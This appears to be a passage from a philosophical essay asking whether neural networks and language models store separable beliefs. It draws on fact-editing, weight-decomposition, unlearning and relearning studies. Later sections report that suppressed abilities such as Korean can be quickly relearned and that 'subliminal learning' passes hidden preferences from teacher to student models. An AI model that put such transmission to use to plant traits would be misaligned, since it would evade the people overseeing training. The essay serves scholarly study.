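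A third objection is that the definition is circular, because it explains tacit knowledge of names using tacit knowledge of predicates, and the reverse. Wright accepts that understanding a name involves being able to combine it with predicates one understands, but wants each disposition described independently of the others. The mirror requirement avoids this circularity because it refers only to judgements about whole sentences and the states that cause them.

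Wright's alternative begins with homing pigeons. To explain how a pigeon finds its way home, a theorist could write a program that turns information about an unfamiliar place into a direction of flight, and then investigate how the bird's body carries out the program. The program's axioms would not need to match brain states one-to-one. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that this proposal presupposes the mirror requirement instead of replacing it. The proposal does seem to need some such requirement, since two programs can give the same directions, and only some match with the bird's internal workings could show which one the bird uses.

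### Whether these states are beliefs

Evans did not think that tacit knowledge was belief in the ordinary sense. Wright illustrates the difference with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. People might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous, but this "belief" only keeps the rat away from the food. A person who believed the food was poisonous might also warn the family, give it to an enemy or eat a little more each day to build up resistance, depending on what else the person believed and wanted. A state that helps a speaker interpret *a* is more like the rat's, because it contributes only to understanding sentences.

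According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, Davies identifies three ways in which tacit knowledge differs from ordinary knowledge. Speakers cannot bring it to consciousness, they have only a tacit grasp of the concepts involved, and they cannot combine it with other knowledge to draw conclusions. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* argues that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge at all, because it has no connection with reasons or justification.

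These doubts don't apply to Abe's belief about Ms Smith. He can use it to place a bet, decide whether to telephone her or estimate whether the proposal will pass, so it is a belief by Evans's standard. Whether a separate state underlies it is a further question. Both questions, whether something meets Evans's standard and whether it has a separate state, also arise for a language model. A state that affected only how the model completed one phrase would resemble the rat's aversion, however separate it was from everything else.

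### Davies's argument about neural networks

Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations could have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out the argument, which Davies made in 1990, and tries to answer it. Davies has three requirements:

- **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something.
- **Causal systematicity.** When several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a common mechanism produces the outputs.
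- **Syntactic structure.** Inputs that are alike in meaning share a physical property that engages the common mechanism.

Budding illustrates both cases with a network that names the city where a landmark stands. The network would be causally systematic if one mechanism handled every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another handled every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate. If it had instead memorised the answer to each prompt separately, it would be like a speaker with the list.

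Davies's argument concerns the third requirement. A traditional computer program can use the same symbol for "coffee" wherever the word occurs. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activity across many units represents coffee, and this pattern differs between contexts such as "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". The patterns for coffee have no property that they all share, so nothing ensures that they engage the same mechanism. Davies concludes that the network lacks causal systematicity and therefore lacks tacit knowledge.

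The argument does not establish that different patterns involve different mechanisms. A single mechanism can respond to a range of inputs, as a thermostat responds to any temperature below its setting. Budding's reply depends on a similar possibility.

### Budding's reply

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which represents each word or piece of a word by a long list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can be treated as points in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. Budding proposes that inputs with similar meanings need not have any property in common, as long as their closeness in this space leads the network to process them with a shared mechanism.

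A network could treat two similar inputs differently, so being close together doesn't guarantee that they share a mechanism. Budding acknowledges that identical processing is difficult to confirm, and relies on indirect evidence from experiments that change a network's weights.

The main evidence comes from a 2022 study in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited individual facts in early language models such as GPT-J. In one example, they edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to differently worded prompts about the same fact and left most unrelated answers unchanged. If a network had memorised every prompt separately, changing its answer to one wording should not have changed its answers to the others. Budding therefore takes the results as preliminary evidence that some models have a common mechanism for each fact. Davies wanted this kind of evidence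 from revision, although the researchers changed the network directly instead of giving it new information.

However, some edits failed to carry over, and others affected unrelated facts. Budding also discusses a 2023 study by Peter Hase and colleagues, who found that editing other parts of a network could work about as well as editing the place where the earlier method located the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the network stored the fact, which may be spread over several layers. Budding thinks it is reasonable to expect similar mechanisms in newer models, but the editing results don't establish this.

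To distinguish Abe from Bob, an experimenter would have to change the state behind the answer about the party and then ask about Ms Smith. Changing the answer to differently worded questions about Ms Smith would not distinguish them either, because each could have one mechanism that handles every way of asking how she will vote.

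## The view that neural networks hold no separate beliefs

If we ask whether one internal state or two lies behind Bob's answers, we assume that his states are separate from one another. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* that some neural networks have no such separate states. Such a network can have information about many things, but no part of it is the belief that dogs have fur or the belief that fish have gills. They conclude that if human memory works the same way, there are no beliefs, just as there are no witches. This position is a form of eliminativism. It concerns whole beliefs, unlike Davies's argument about networks, which concerned concepts such as coffee.

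### Propositional modularity

The argument depends on what a state must be like to count as a belief. According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete states that have meaning and help to cause other beliefs and behaviour. They call these claims propositional modularity.

If beliefs are functionally discrete, a person can gain or lose them one at a time. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but having forgotten nothing else. Someone who had never heard of cars or refrigerators couldn't have this belief, but a person with the necessary background beliefs can gain or lose it without the rest changing.

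A person can also reason from one belief without using another that supports the same conclusion. Suppose Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying. If he does, we ordinarily assume there is a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

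In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan (1995) doubts that anyone can lose exactly one belief. In her version of the Henry example, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, so he also stops believing that he unplugged something. The distinction between bases and belief sets removes most of this difficulty. When Henry loses one sentence from his base, his belief set loses everything that depended on it. Propositional modularity is therefore most plausible as a claim about the base.

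### Networks A and B

Some older psychological models of memory clearly have this property. In a semantic network, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete the node for one proposition without changing the rest of the network. It also makes sense to ask which nodes were active during a particular search.

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small neural network, Network A, to classify 16 sentences as true or false. They coded each sentence as 16 ones and zeros, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature, so that "Dogs have fur" became 11000011 00001111. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training continued until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences and below 0.1 for all six false ones. They trained Network B in the same way on the same sentences plus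 a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs", which they counted as true.

Each network has 68 connection weights and five biases (numbers added to a unit's total input). Many of these numbers affect each answer, and each number affects many answers. Ramsey and colleagues found that B's numbers differed from A's throughout the network, rather than in one place that could be the seventeenth belief. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether B's representation of "Fish have eggs" affected its answer to a question about dogs.

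The comparison between A and B is weaker evidence than it seems, because two networks trained on the same sentences from different random starting weights would usually end up with different weights too. Even if B stored the extra sentence separately, comparing its weights with A's might not reveal where.

Ramsey and colleagues' conclusion also applies only if the right model of human memory is a network that spreads its information widely, has hidden units with no individual meanings, and is an alternative to psychological theories rather than a description of how the brain carries them out. They say it is too early to know whether such models will succeed. They also accept that someone who finds it absurd to deny that beliefs exist can use the same argument to conclude that these models of human memory are wrong.

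### A network without a base

A dispositionalist could accept part of this argument and still hold that networks have beliefs. On this view, Network A believes that dogs have fur because it reliably gives that answer, even though it has no separate item with that content. The network would then have beliefs without having a belief base.

Network A was trained on "Dogs have legs" but not "Cats have legs", yet it correctly classified both as true. In a semantic network, an engineer could check whether "Cats have legs" had its own node or followed from other entries. In Network A, both answers come from the same 73 numbers, and nothing in them marks one as stored and the other as derived. The training records show which sentence was included, but they are not part of the network.

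Suppose a network of this kind gave the answers that Abe and Bob share. After training on the news that the party opposes the subsidy, it might predict that Ms Smith will vote for the proposal, as Abe does, or against it, as Bob does. On Ramsey and colleagues' view, neither result would show which base the network had before training, because it had no base. This conclusion does not apply to the earlier toy networks with weights u, v and w, but only because each weight has an identifiable function.

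### Replies about discreteness

Egan's main objection is that a representation can have effects without occupying a separate part of a network. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a single thing that causes the disease. Its chemical structure may not count as a single unit in biochemistry, but nobody concludes that the gene has no effects. Similarly, beliefs could be discrete in psychology even if nothing discrete corresponds to them in a description of a network's weights and units.

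This shows that Ramsey and colleagues need a further argument to conclude from scattered storage that a network has no beliefs, but not that any particular network has discrete beliefs at the higher level. To show that, a defender of bases would need a way to trace the effects of one belief, as geneticists can trace the effects of one gene.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, try to meet that demand with a working example. They take their opponents to assume that whenever the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. Their network is meant to be a counterexample, and Egan says that a single distributed representation can be added to it or deleted from it. A sceptic could still ask whether the parts that act separately are the same ones that are widely distributed.

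Another suggestion is to look for beliefs in the network's activity instead of its weights. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its hidden units produce the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12), and each sentence produces its own pattern. Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last, whereas a network has only one pattern of activity at a time. Most readers, for example, have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials. They also reject the idea that a belief could be the network's lasting disposition to produce such a pattern, because in their view the disposition for one sentence isn't separable from the others and so can't be active while the others are inactive.

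The philosopher Andy Clark proposes that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it. This test doesn't require beliefs to be separate parts. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help wouldn't have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* with the example of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train did nothing. The same problem arises for any experiment that removes a piece of information and checks whether the answer changes.

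### Replies about common sense

Clark and Dennett also deny that common sense makes any claim about how beliefs are stored. On Dennett's account of belief as a pattern in behaviour, no discovery about networks could show that there are no believers. Egan agrees that common sense leaves the mind's internal organisation open, though she still holds that beliefs cause behaviour. Bogdan (2015) reaches a similar conclusion by treating common-sense psychology as a practice in which people share information about one another, rather than as a theory of the mind's design.

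Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, answers that philosophers cannot settle what ordinary people assume just by thinking about it, though he and others have tried. Somebody would have to study those assumptions, as psychologists have studied people's often surprising assumptions about physics.

Stich also came to doubt a later step in the argument, from the claim that common sense is badly wrong about beliefs to the conclusion that there are none. Early astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but the planets existed, whereas phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning released, did not exist. Stich suspects that in cases like belief, nothing determines which comparison is right. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Ramsey argued in 2007 that networks of this kind contain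 no inner representations at all.

These disputes bear more on eliminativism than on whether networks have belief bases. Even if common sense makes no claim about how beliefs are stored, a network might still lack a belief base. Whether it has one depends on whether its information is stored in separable pieces, which researchers can now investigate in language models.

### Storage that overlaps but can be separated

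Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might contain a discrete code that nobody had yet discovered, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. They considered a comparison with a word processor, which may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory. Somebody who understood the system could still erase that sentence without changing the others. They replied that critics had to show such a code was likely in a neural network, not merely possible.

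Current language models seem to store information in overlapping ways. Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more features than it has units. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this works best for features that rarely occur together, because they seldom interfere, but that it makes individual units hard to interpret. It also notes that later research could refute the theory. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) applies the idea to facts, stating that a model that encounters more facts than it has available dimensions must store some of them in overlapping directions.

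But overlap doesn't rule out separate storage. Suppose one layer of a network receives two numbers, x and y, and outputs 3x + y and x + 3y. Its four weights are 3, 1, 1 and 3. We can write the layer as the sum of two parts. The first part contributes 2x + 2y to each output, while the second contributes x − y to the first output and y − x to the second. Let the input (1, 1) stand for a question about dogs and (1, −1) for a question about fish.

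| Question | Input | Whole layer | Part one | Part two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| Fish | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |

Removing part two changes all four weights to 2. The layer loses its answer about fish, but its answer about dogs stays the same. Every weight contributed to both answers, yet the two were separable. So Ramsey and colleagues cannot infer that a network has no separate beliefs just because each of its weights serves many purposes.

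The example also shows why separate parts are hard to identify. If the questions had instead used the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), a different division would have worked, with one part contributing 3x and x to the two outputs and the other contributing y and 3y. Each question would then need only one part. The weights are the same in both cases, so the weights alone do not determine the division.

### Decomposing a language model's weights

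In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts in a small language model with 67 million parameters. Their method searches for simple components that add up to the model's weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Removing any combination of the unneeded components should also have little effect on the output. To enforce this, the method tries the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

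Bushnaq and colleagues divided 24 of the model's tables of weights into 38,912 possible components, about 10,000 of which had a role. On average, the model needed 205 of these, or about 2 per cent, at each position in a text. One pair of components detects the word "it" followed by certain forms of the verb "to be". The researchers also traced how components work together to close brackets or choose between words such as "his" and "her", and edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

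The reconstruction is poor. With unneeded components wholly or partly removed, the model performed only as well as the original had after 8 to 27 per cent of its training, depending on the method of removal. The output held up fairly well under a short search for damaging combinations of removals, but a search eight times as long found combinations that ruined it. Bushnaq and colleagues also assume that networks have distinct parts that do different things on different inputs, and acknowledge in a footnote that whether such mechanisms exist in real networks is partly a philosophical question. The small number of components needed at each position supports the assumption, but the poor reconstruction gives some reason to doubt it.

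Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow down the competing divisions by linking each component to features in the model's activity that it reads or writes. They apply the method to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. Linking components to features gives a principled reason to prefer one division, but the result then depends on how they identified the features.

### One fact in several places

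The components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe carry out steps in processing language, and none of them is a belief like Henry's. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, looked for individual facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. They tested each fact in several formats, including open questions, multiple-choice questions and true-or-false statements. For each combination of fact and format, they searched for a small group of a model's internal units that was necessary for the answer but not for other facts or formats.

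They found such groups in all four models they examined. When they tested one model on countries' official languages, removing a group reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts in that format, and on the same fact in other formats, fell by at most 8 per cent. The groups for different formats were almost entirely separate, even when the method did not require this.

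Ramsey and colleagues had said that, for their networks, it made no sense to claim that one piece of information played a part on a given occasion while another stayed idle. In these language models, such claims make sense and researchers can test them. But the pieces are narrower than ordinary beliefs. Henry's belief about the keys guides him whether he is looking for them, telling his wife where they are or answering a quiz, whereas each of these groups mainly helps the model answer a question asked in one way.

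A second experiment tracked a model during training. If two formats drew on the same store, then once the model could give a fact in one and was competent at the other, it should have been able to give the fact in both. In 47.9 per cent of the cases tested, it couldn't do so by the expected point.

Elhelo and colleagues designed their search to find separable groups, and they don't claim to have found every place where a model stores a fact. They also used only facts that the models reliably got right in every format. Stich's point about Clouseau applies here too. When one model wrote out its reasoning before answering, removing a group reduced its accuracy less, apparently because the model could use groups associated with other formats. So a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the removed group normally plays no part.

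Forgetting is also less clear-cut in language models than in Henry's case. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that trained a model on facts one after another. The model stopped giving some earlier facts in answer to any test question, and often gave the newest fact instead. But when training had used repeated statements of a fact, a plain statement of it still kept about 69 per cent of the original gain in log-probability (probability on a logarithmic scale). The model behaved as though it had lost an item from its base, although much of what it had learned was still there.

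These findings weaken the premise that widely distributed networks have no separable contents, at least for language models. They don't establish that each belief has its own place. A model may store Ms Smith's vote in one place for open questions and in another for true-or-false questions, and only one of these stores may depend on its information about the party. The model would then resemble Abe when asked one kind of question and Bob when asked the other, so there would be no single answer to which belief base it holds.

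## Do networks with matched outputs learn differently afterwards?

Researchers can look for a hidden difference between two networks without finding where either stores a fact. They match the networks' outputs, train both on the same new information, and see whether the outputs diverge. Divergence is evidence of different stored beliefs only if the outputs matched closely beforehand on more than a short list of questions. It also has to be of the right kind, as some very small networks show.

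### Speed and spread

A simple network might have one input, x, and two weights, a and b, and output a·b·x. Networks with weights (a, b) of (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both output x, so they match on every input.

We now train both networks to output 2 when the input is 1 by reducing half the squared error, ½(ab − 2)². Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce this quantity. Both outputs start 1 below the target, so at a learning rate of 0.1 the first step adds 0.1 × b to a and 0.1 × a to b.

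| Weights before | Weights after one step | New output for x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (4, 0.25) | (4.025, 0.65) | about 2.62 |

The first network has gone about a fifth of the way to the target, while the second has overshot it. This difference is no reason to say that they stored different beliefs. Each network can only multiply its input by a number, so once both have learned to output 2 for an input of 1, their outputs match again for every input. Lowering the second network's learning rate to about 0.013 would also bring its output after the first step to 1.21.

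The toy networks that resemble Abe and Bob show the opposite pattern. As before, both output u for the party and v + wu for Ms Smith. The weights (u, v, w) are (1, 1, 0) in the network like Abe and (1, 0, 1) in the one like Bob. Training on the party changes u equally fast in both networks, but it changes the answer about Ms Smith only in the one like Bob.

The next table shows the answers after we train either the answer about the party or the answer about Ms Smith from 1 towards 0, for a single step at a learning rate of 0.1.

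| Network | Question trained | Party | Ms Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Abe | Party | 0.9 | 1 |
| Like Bob | Party | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Like Abe | Ms Smith | 1 | 0.8 |
| Like Bob | Ms Smith | 0.9 | 0.71 |

When Bob heard that Ms Smith would vote against the subsidy, he had to choose between giving up p and giving up p↔q. Gradient descent instead lowers all three weights in his network by 0.1.

A difference in speed therefore doesn't show that two networks had different bases. A difference in which other answers change is better evidence, though not proof. For small steps of plain gradient descent, the influence between two questions is symmetrical. Training on either the party question or the Ms Smith question moved the answer to the other by 0.1. Support between beliefs need not be symmetrical, since Bob has to give up q if he loses p but can lose q and keep p.

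### Exact matches in linear networks

Much larger networks can also have different weights and the same output. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W₁ to get the activity of its hidden units, then multiplies that by a second table W₂ to get the output W₂W₁x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every pair of tables that fits a given set of training data as well as possible. One way to get from one such pair to another is to replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible table. Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, so the output is the same for every input. The change from (1, 1) to (4, 0.25) is the simplest case, in which each table is a single number.

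Networks with matched outputs can differ almost without limit in their hidden activity. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belonged in a hierarchy, and Braun and colleagues chose weights that made its hidden activity for those items trace the outline of an elephant. Some of the solutions they describe agree only on the training data and could give different answers on other inputs. Others compute exactly the same function on all inputs, and their hidden activity can still differ this much.

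Braun and colleagues did not train their matched networks on anything new, but other work on linear networks makes it possible to predict what would happen. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, give a formula for how training on one input affects the output for another. For a network with a single output, training on x changes the answer to x′ by approximately

rate × error × (h·h′ + |W₂|² x·x′)

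Here h and h′ are the hidden activity for the two inputs, and their product h·h′ is large when the two patterns of activity are similar. Since networks with matched outputs can have different hidden activity, training them on the same example can change their outputs for other inputs differently.

For example, two versions of a network with two hidden units might each answer two questions, encoded as (1, 0) and (0, 1). In one version each question activates its own hidden unit, and in the other both activate the same unit. With suitable output weights, both versions add their two inputs, so they match on every input. If both are then trained to move the answer to the first question from 1 towards 0, after one step at a learning rate of 0.1 the answer to the second question is still 1 in the version with separate units but has fallen to 0.9 in the version with a shared unit.

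Dominé and colleagues also worked out the whole course of training for networks in which one layer has larger weights than the other. This imbalance alone can change how fast a network learns and what hidden activity it develops.

An experimenter could look for such a difference by adding noise to the networks. Braun and colleagues prove that noise in the inputs cannot separate two networks that compute the same function, but that noise in the weights can. In the first toy example, adding 0.1 to one of the weights in (1, 1) raises the output for x = 1 from 1 to 1.1, while adding 0.1 to the smaller weight in (4, 0.25) raises it to 1.4. Sensitivity to noise in the weights is therefore no better than speed as a sign of different beliefs, because these two networks differ only in which two weights they multiply to get 1.

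### Two drawings of a skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, changed weights by hand in two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour at every pixel. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

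Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, some weights control a recognisable feature, such as the height of the mouth, and the two sides of the face usually change together. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. They call the trained network's organisation "fractured", because it seems to compute the two sides separately, and "entangled", because features that should be independent affect one another. They published the results of every single-weight test. They also found the same contrast when they changed many weights at once in random directions.

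The two networks' outputs match very closely, although they could still differ at positions between the pixels or beyond the edge of the picture. The result also concerns which parts of the picture change together, so it resembles the difference between Abe and Bob more than a difference in speed does. But Kumar and colleagues did not train the two networks on a new picture. They expect a fractured network to learn less well, because correcting one side of the face wouldn't correct the other. Training adjusts all the weights at once, though, and the combined changes might keep the face symmetrical. One could test this by training both networks to widen the left side of the mouth and checking whether the right side also widens.

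### Relearning Korean

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained matched networks on something new. They began with two language models of the same design, each with about 100 million weights. They trained one on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, and the other, which they call the oracle, on only the English.

They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text. If the imitation were perfect, the bilingual model would behave as though it had never seen Korean. For comparison, they trained a network with random weights to imitate the oracle in the same way. The KL divergence from the oracle, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, approached zero for both networks.

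Finally, they trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens. The formerly bilingual model improved much faster than the other two. The fresh network improved at nearly the same pace as the oracle.

The experiment gave the same result for arithmetic. The models had about 300 million weights and learned from a mixture of English text and arithmetic problems, some written as equations and some as short stories about marbles or cookies. One model learned all four operations, while the oracle learned only addition and subtraction. After imitating the oracle, the first model relearned multiplication and division much faster than either the oracle or a fresh network that had imitated the oracle learned them.

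Lee and colleagues' results partly address whether the formerly bilingual model just had weights on a more convenient scale, like (4, 0.25) in the toy example. The researchers repeated the relearning at ten learning rates, the highest a thousand times the lowest, and the model that had once known Korean was ahead at all of them. It also stayed ahead when they compared each model's best result across the ten rates. That comparison should largely cancel out a difference in overall scale, but it wouldn't cancel out an imbalance between particular layers.

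The divergence came close to zero but did not reach it, so traces of Korean might also have survived in the bilingual model's outputs. Imperfect imitation alone can't explain why that model relearned Korean quickly, because the fresh network also imitated imperfectly and did not learn it quickly. But the fresh network had never known Korean, so its errors could not have contained traces of an earlier ability. The match was also limited to the kinds of text used for imitation.

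Even a perfect match in outputs would not rule out fast relearning. Braun and colleagues list several changes that leave a network's outputs exactly the same, such as adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. If that unit responds to Korean verb endings, training can bring it into use by changing those weights, whereas a network without the unit has to develop one first.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the old weights are responsible for fast relearning. They first used an ordinary unlearning method to suppress a model's Korean. Then they copied the model, mixed a different proportion of random noise into each copy's weights, and trained the copies to imitate the suppressed model until they recovered at least 95 per cent of its performance on English or used up the training text. The outputs were matched less closely than in the first experiment, but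 the copies relearned Korean steadily more slowly as the proportion of noise rose and less of the original weights remained.

These experiments give good evidence that similar outputs don't guarantee similar learning later on. They are weaker evidence that the model still stored Korean, because Lee and colleagues measured how fast the models learned Korean. Training the same models on a third language would test whether the formerly bilingual model's old weights are useful for learning new languages in general. The toy network results are also a reason to check what else changes during learning, by teaching the models a few Korean words and testing them on others.

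### Reversed training orders

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether a network's early training still affects its internal activity after long further training. The experiment used 20 pairs of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence.

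Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks classified at least 97 per cent of the test images correctly and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this standard within 10,000 training steps. For these pairs, a score based on the similarity of internal activity in two layers averaged 0.139, where 0 means complete agreement. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 steps, so the difference showed no sign of disappearing. The difference also appeared when both stages of early training used all ten digits and only the orientation of the images differed.

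But the matched networks gave different answers to 3.06 per cent of the test images. To count as matched, each network could misclassify at most 3 per cent, so the two disagreed on about as many images as either could get wrong. Equal accuracy is a loose standard, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images. The difference in internal activity might simply accompany the difference in answers.

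The score is also hard to interpret by itself, since Braun and colleagues have shown how much internal activity can vary without changing what a network computes. Mutlu didn't test whether another shuffle of the same images would have separated the networks as much as reversing the two groups of digits did, so the reversal may have had no special importance.

Mutlu did not train the matched pairs on a new task either. The closest experiment to a test of later learning was to freeze each network after 10,000 steps and train a small new classifier on its internal activity. With 50 labelled examples of each digit, the classifiers did 0.58 percentage points better on average when the network had learned the low digits first. With 500 examples, the average difference was only 0.09 points. Any lasting effect of training order on what the networks could learn was very small in this test.

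### When unrelated answers change

The results from the toy networks are a reason to check which other answers change when a network learns something. But training can also change answers that have no logical connection with what the network was taught. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an example, which they called subliminal learning. A teacher language model with a preference for some animal writes lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists often acquires the same preference, although the lists contain no references to animals.

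Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated this with a language model of about 7 billion weights. Before training, the model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1 per cent of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats, it did so in 91.1 per cent. When the numbers came from a teacher with no such preference, the figure was 2.9 per cent.

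They explain the effect using a small network that recognises digits. It has ten outputs for the digits and several extra outputs that aren't used for classification, all computed from the same hidden layer. Training the teacher to recognise digits changes the hidden layer, which changes the extra outputs too. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before training, and learns only to copy the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. To do this it has to change its own hidden layer in much the same way, and it ends up classifying 75.16 per cent of real digits correctly. A student with different starting weights managed 9.52 per cent, about what guessing would give.

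Li and colleagues show why in a simplified case where the teacher and the student each take one small training step. The change in the student's digit outputs is proportional to MMᵀd, where d is the direction in which the teacher's training pushed those outputs and M depends on the weights that both networks started with. Multiplying d by MMᵀ can shrink it or turn it by up to a right angle, so the student's outputs can't move against the direction of the teacher's training. If the two networks start with different weights, the product no longer has this form, and the student isn't guaranteed to move in the right direction.

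Researchers disagree about how general the effect is in language models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In the paper's tests, the effect was strongest when the additional set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when all of the model's weights were trained. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the input. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers when given the instructions used in training, but in 12.9 per cent when given none.

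Later results count against the claim about LoRA. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) describes a variant that works when all the weights are trained. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the original effect in a model with 160 million weights, also when all of them were trained.

Tang and colleagues also showed that a language model can acquire a preference from a teacher with different starting weights, though the effect is usually much smaller. Among students whose preference rose above that of every comparison student, the typical rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were copies of the same model. It was 6.0 points when the two had the same starting weights but had seen their training data in a different order, and 0.8 points when both the weights and the order differed.

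These experiments show that the effects of training depend on the weights a network already has, and that training can change answers unrelated to its content. A person who learned a list of numbers would not infer anything about cats from it. So if two matched networks change different answers after the same training, this resembles the case of Abe and Bob only when the changed answers depend on the belief being trained. The experiments did not test matched networks, because nobody made sure that the students gave the same answers before they trained on the numbers.

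### Fitting two halves of a map together

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) examines whether what a model learns carries over to related questions. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code number, so a model had to infer the layout of the world from the statements. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, and after training their average prediction errors were within 5 per cent of one another.

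Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new kind of question. Given four cities, the model had to state the angle between the line joining the first two and the line joining the last two. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The test questions mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere. Most models learned to answer questions like the training examples, with a median accuracy of 89 per cent. On the mixed questions, the models' best accuracies during fine-tuning ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

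The models differed in where the lesson spread as well as in how fast they learned it. The difference in spread may come from how well each model had fitted the two regions into a single map. Supplying the cities' true coordinates inside a model during both stages of training raised its accuracy on mixed questions from 17 to 90 per cent. Coordinates assigned to the wrong cities gave no improvement.

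Next, Yang and Park tried to turn poor learners into good ones. They continued training two of the poor models on ordinary statements about cities while pushing the models' internal activity towards that of one of the best models, and they kept doing so during fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28 per cent in one model and 27 per cent in the other. Training them to imitate the best model's outputs left accuracy at about 7 per cent. Keeping a poor model's internal activity close to its own earlier activity during fine-tuning didn't help either, so the improvement came from copying the best model's internal activity.

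Two larger models trained on ordinary text showed a similar effect. In the smaller one, copying the activity of a better model raised the score from 0.256 to 0.403 on questions that require combining two facts. The copying worked only in the later layers.

The experiment's weak point is that the outputs matched only partly. Before the imitation training, each poor model agreed with the good one on the most likely next character 81 per cent of the time, and afterwards 83 to 84 per cent. Some of the remaining disagreement probably doesn't matter, because the statements are about arbitrary cities whose code numbers nobody could predict. But some of it could concern how the Americas relate to the rest of the world, which the mixed questions test. If so, the poor models already answered differently from the good one before they learned anything new, and more careful questions would have revealed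 the difference.

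## Does changing one belief change what depends on it?

A more direct way to look for the difference between Abe and Bob is to change one belief and see which other answers follow, as when the news about the party changed Bob's answer about Ms Smith but not Abe's. Researchers have run many tests of this kind on language models. When a model's answer about Ms Smith stays the same, however, there are several possible explanations:

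- The model holds the belief about her vote in its own right, as Abe does.
- The model holds p, q and p↔q, each in its own right. Once it gives up p it can't keep both of the others, and its change policy favours q.
- The experimenter changed how the model answers one question about the party, but the model still has the old information and uses it elsewhere.

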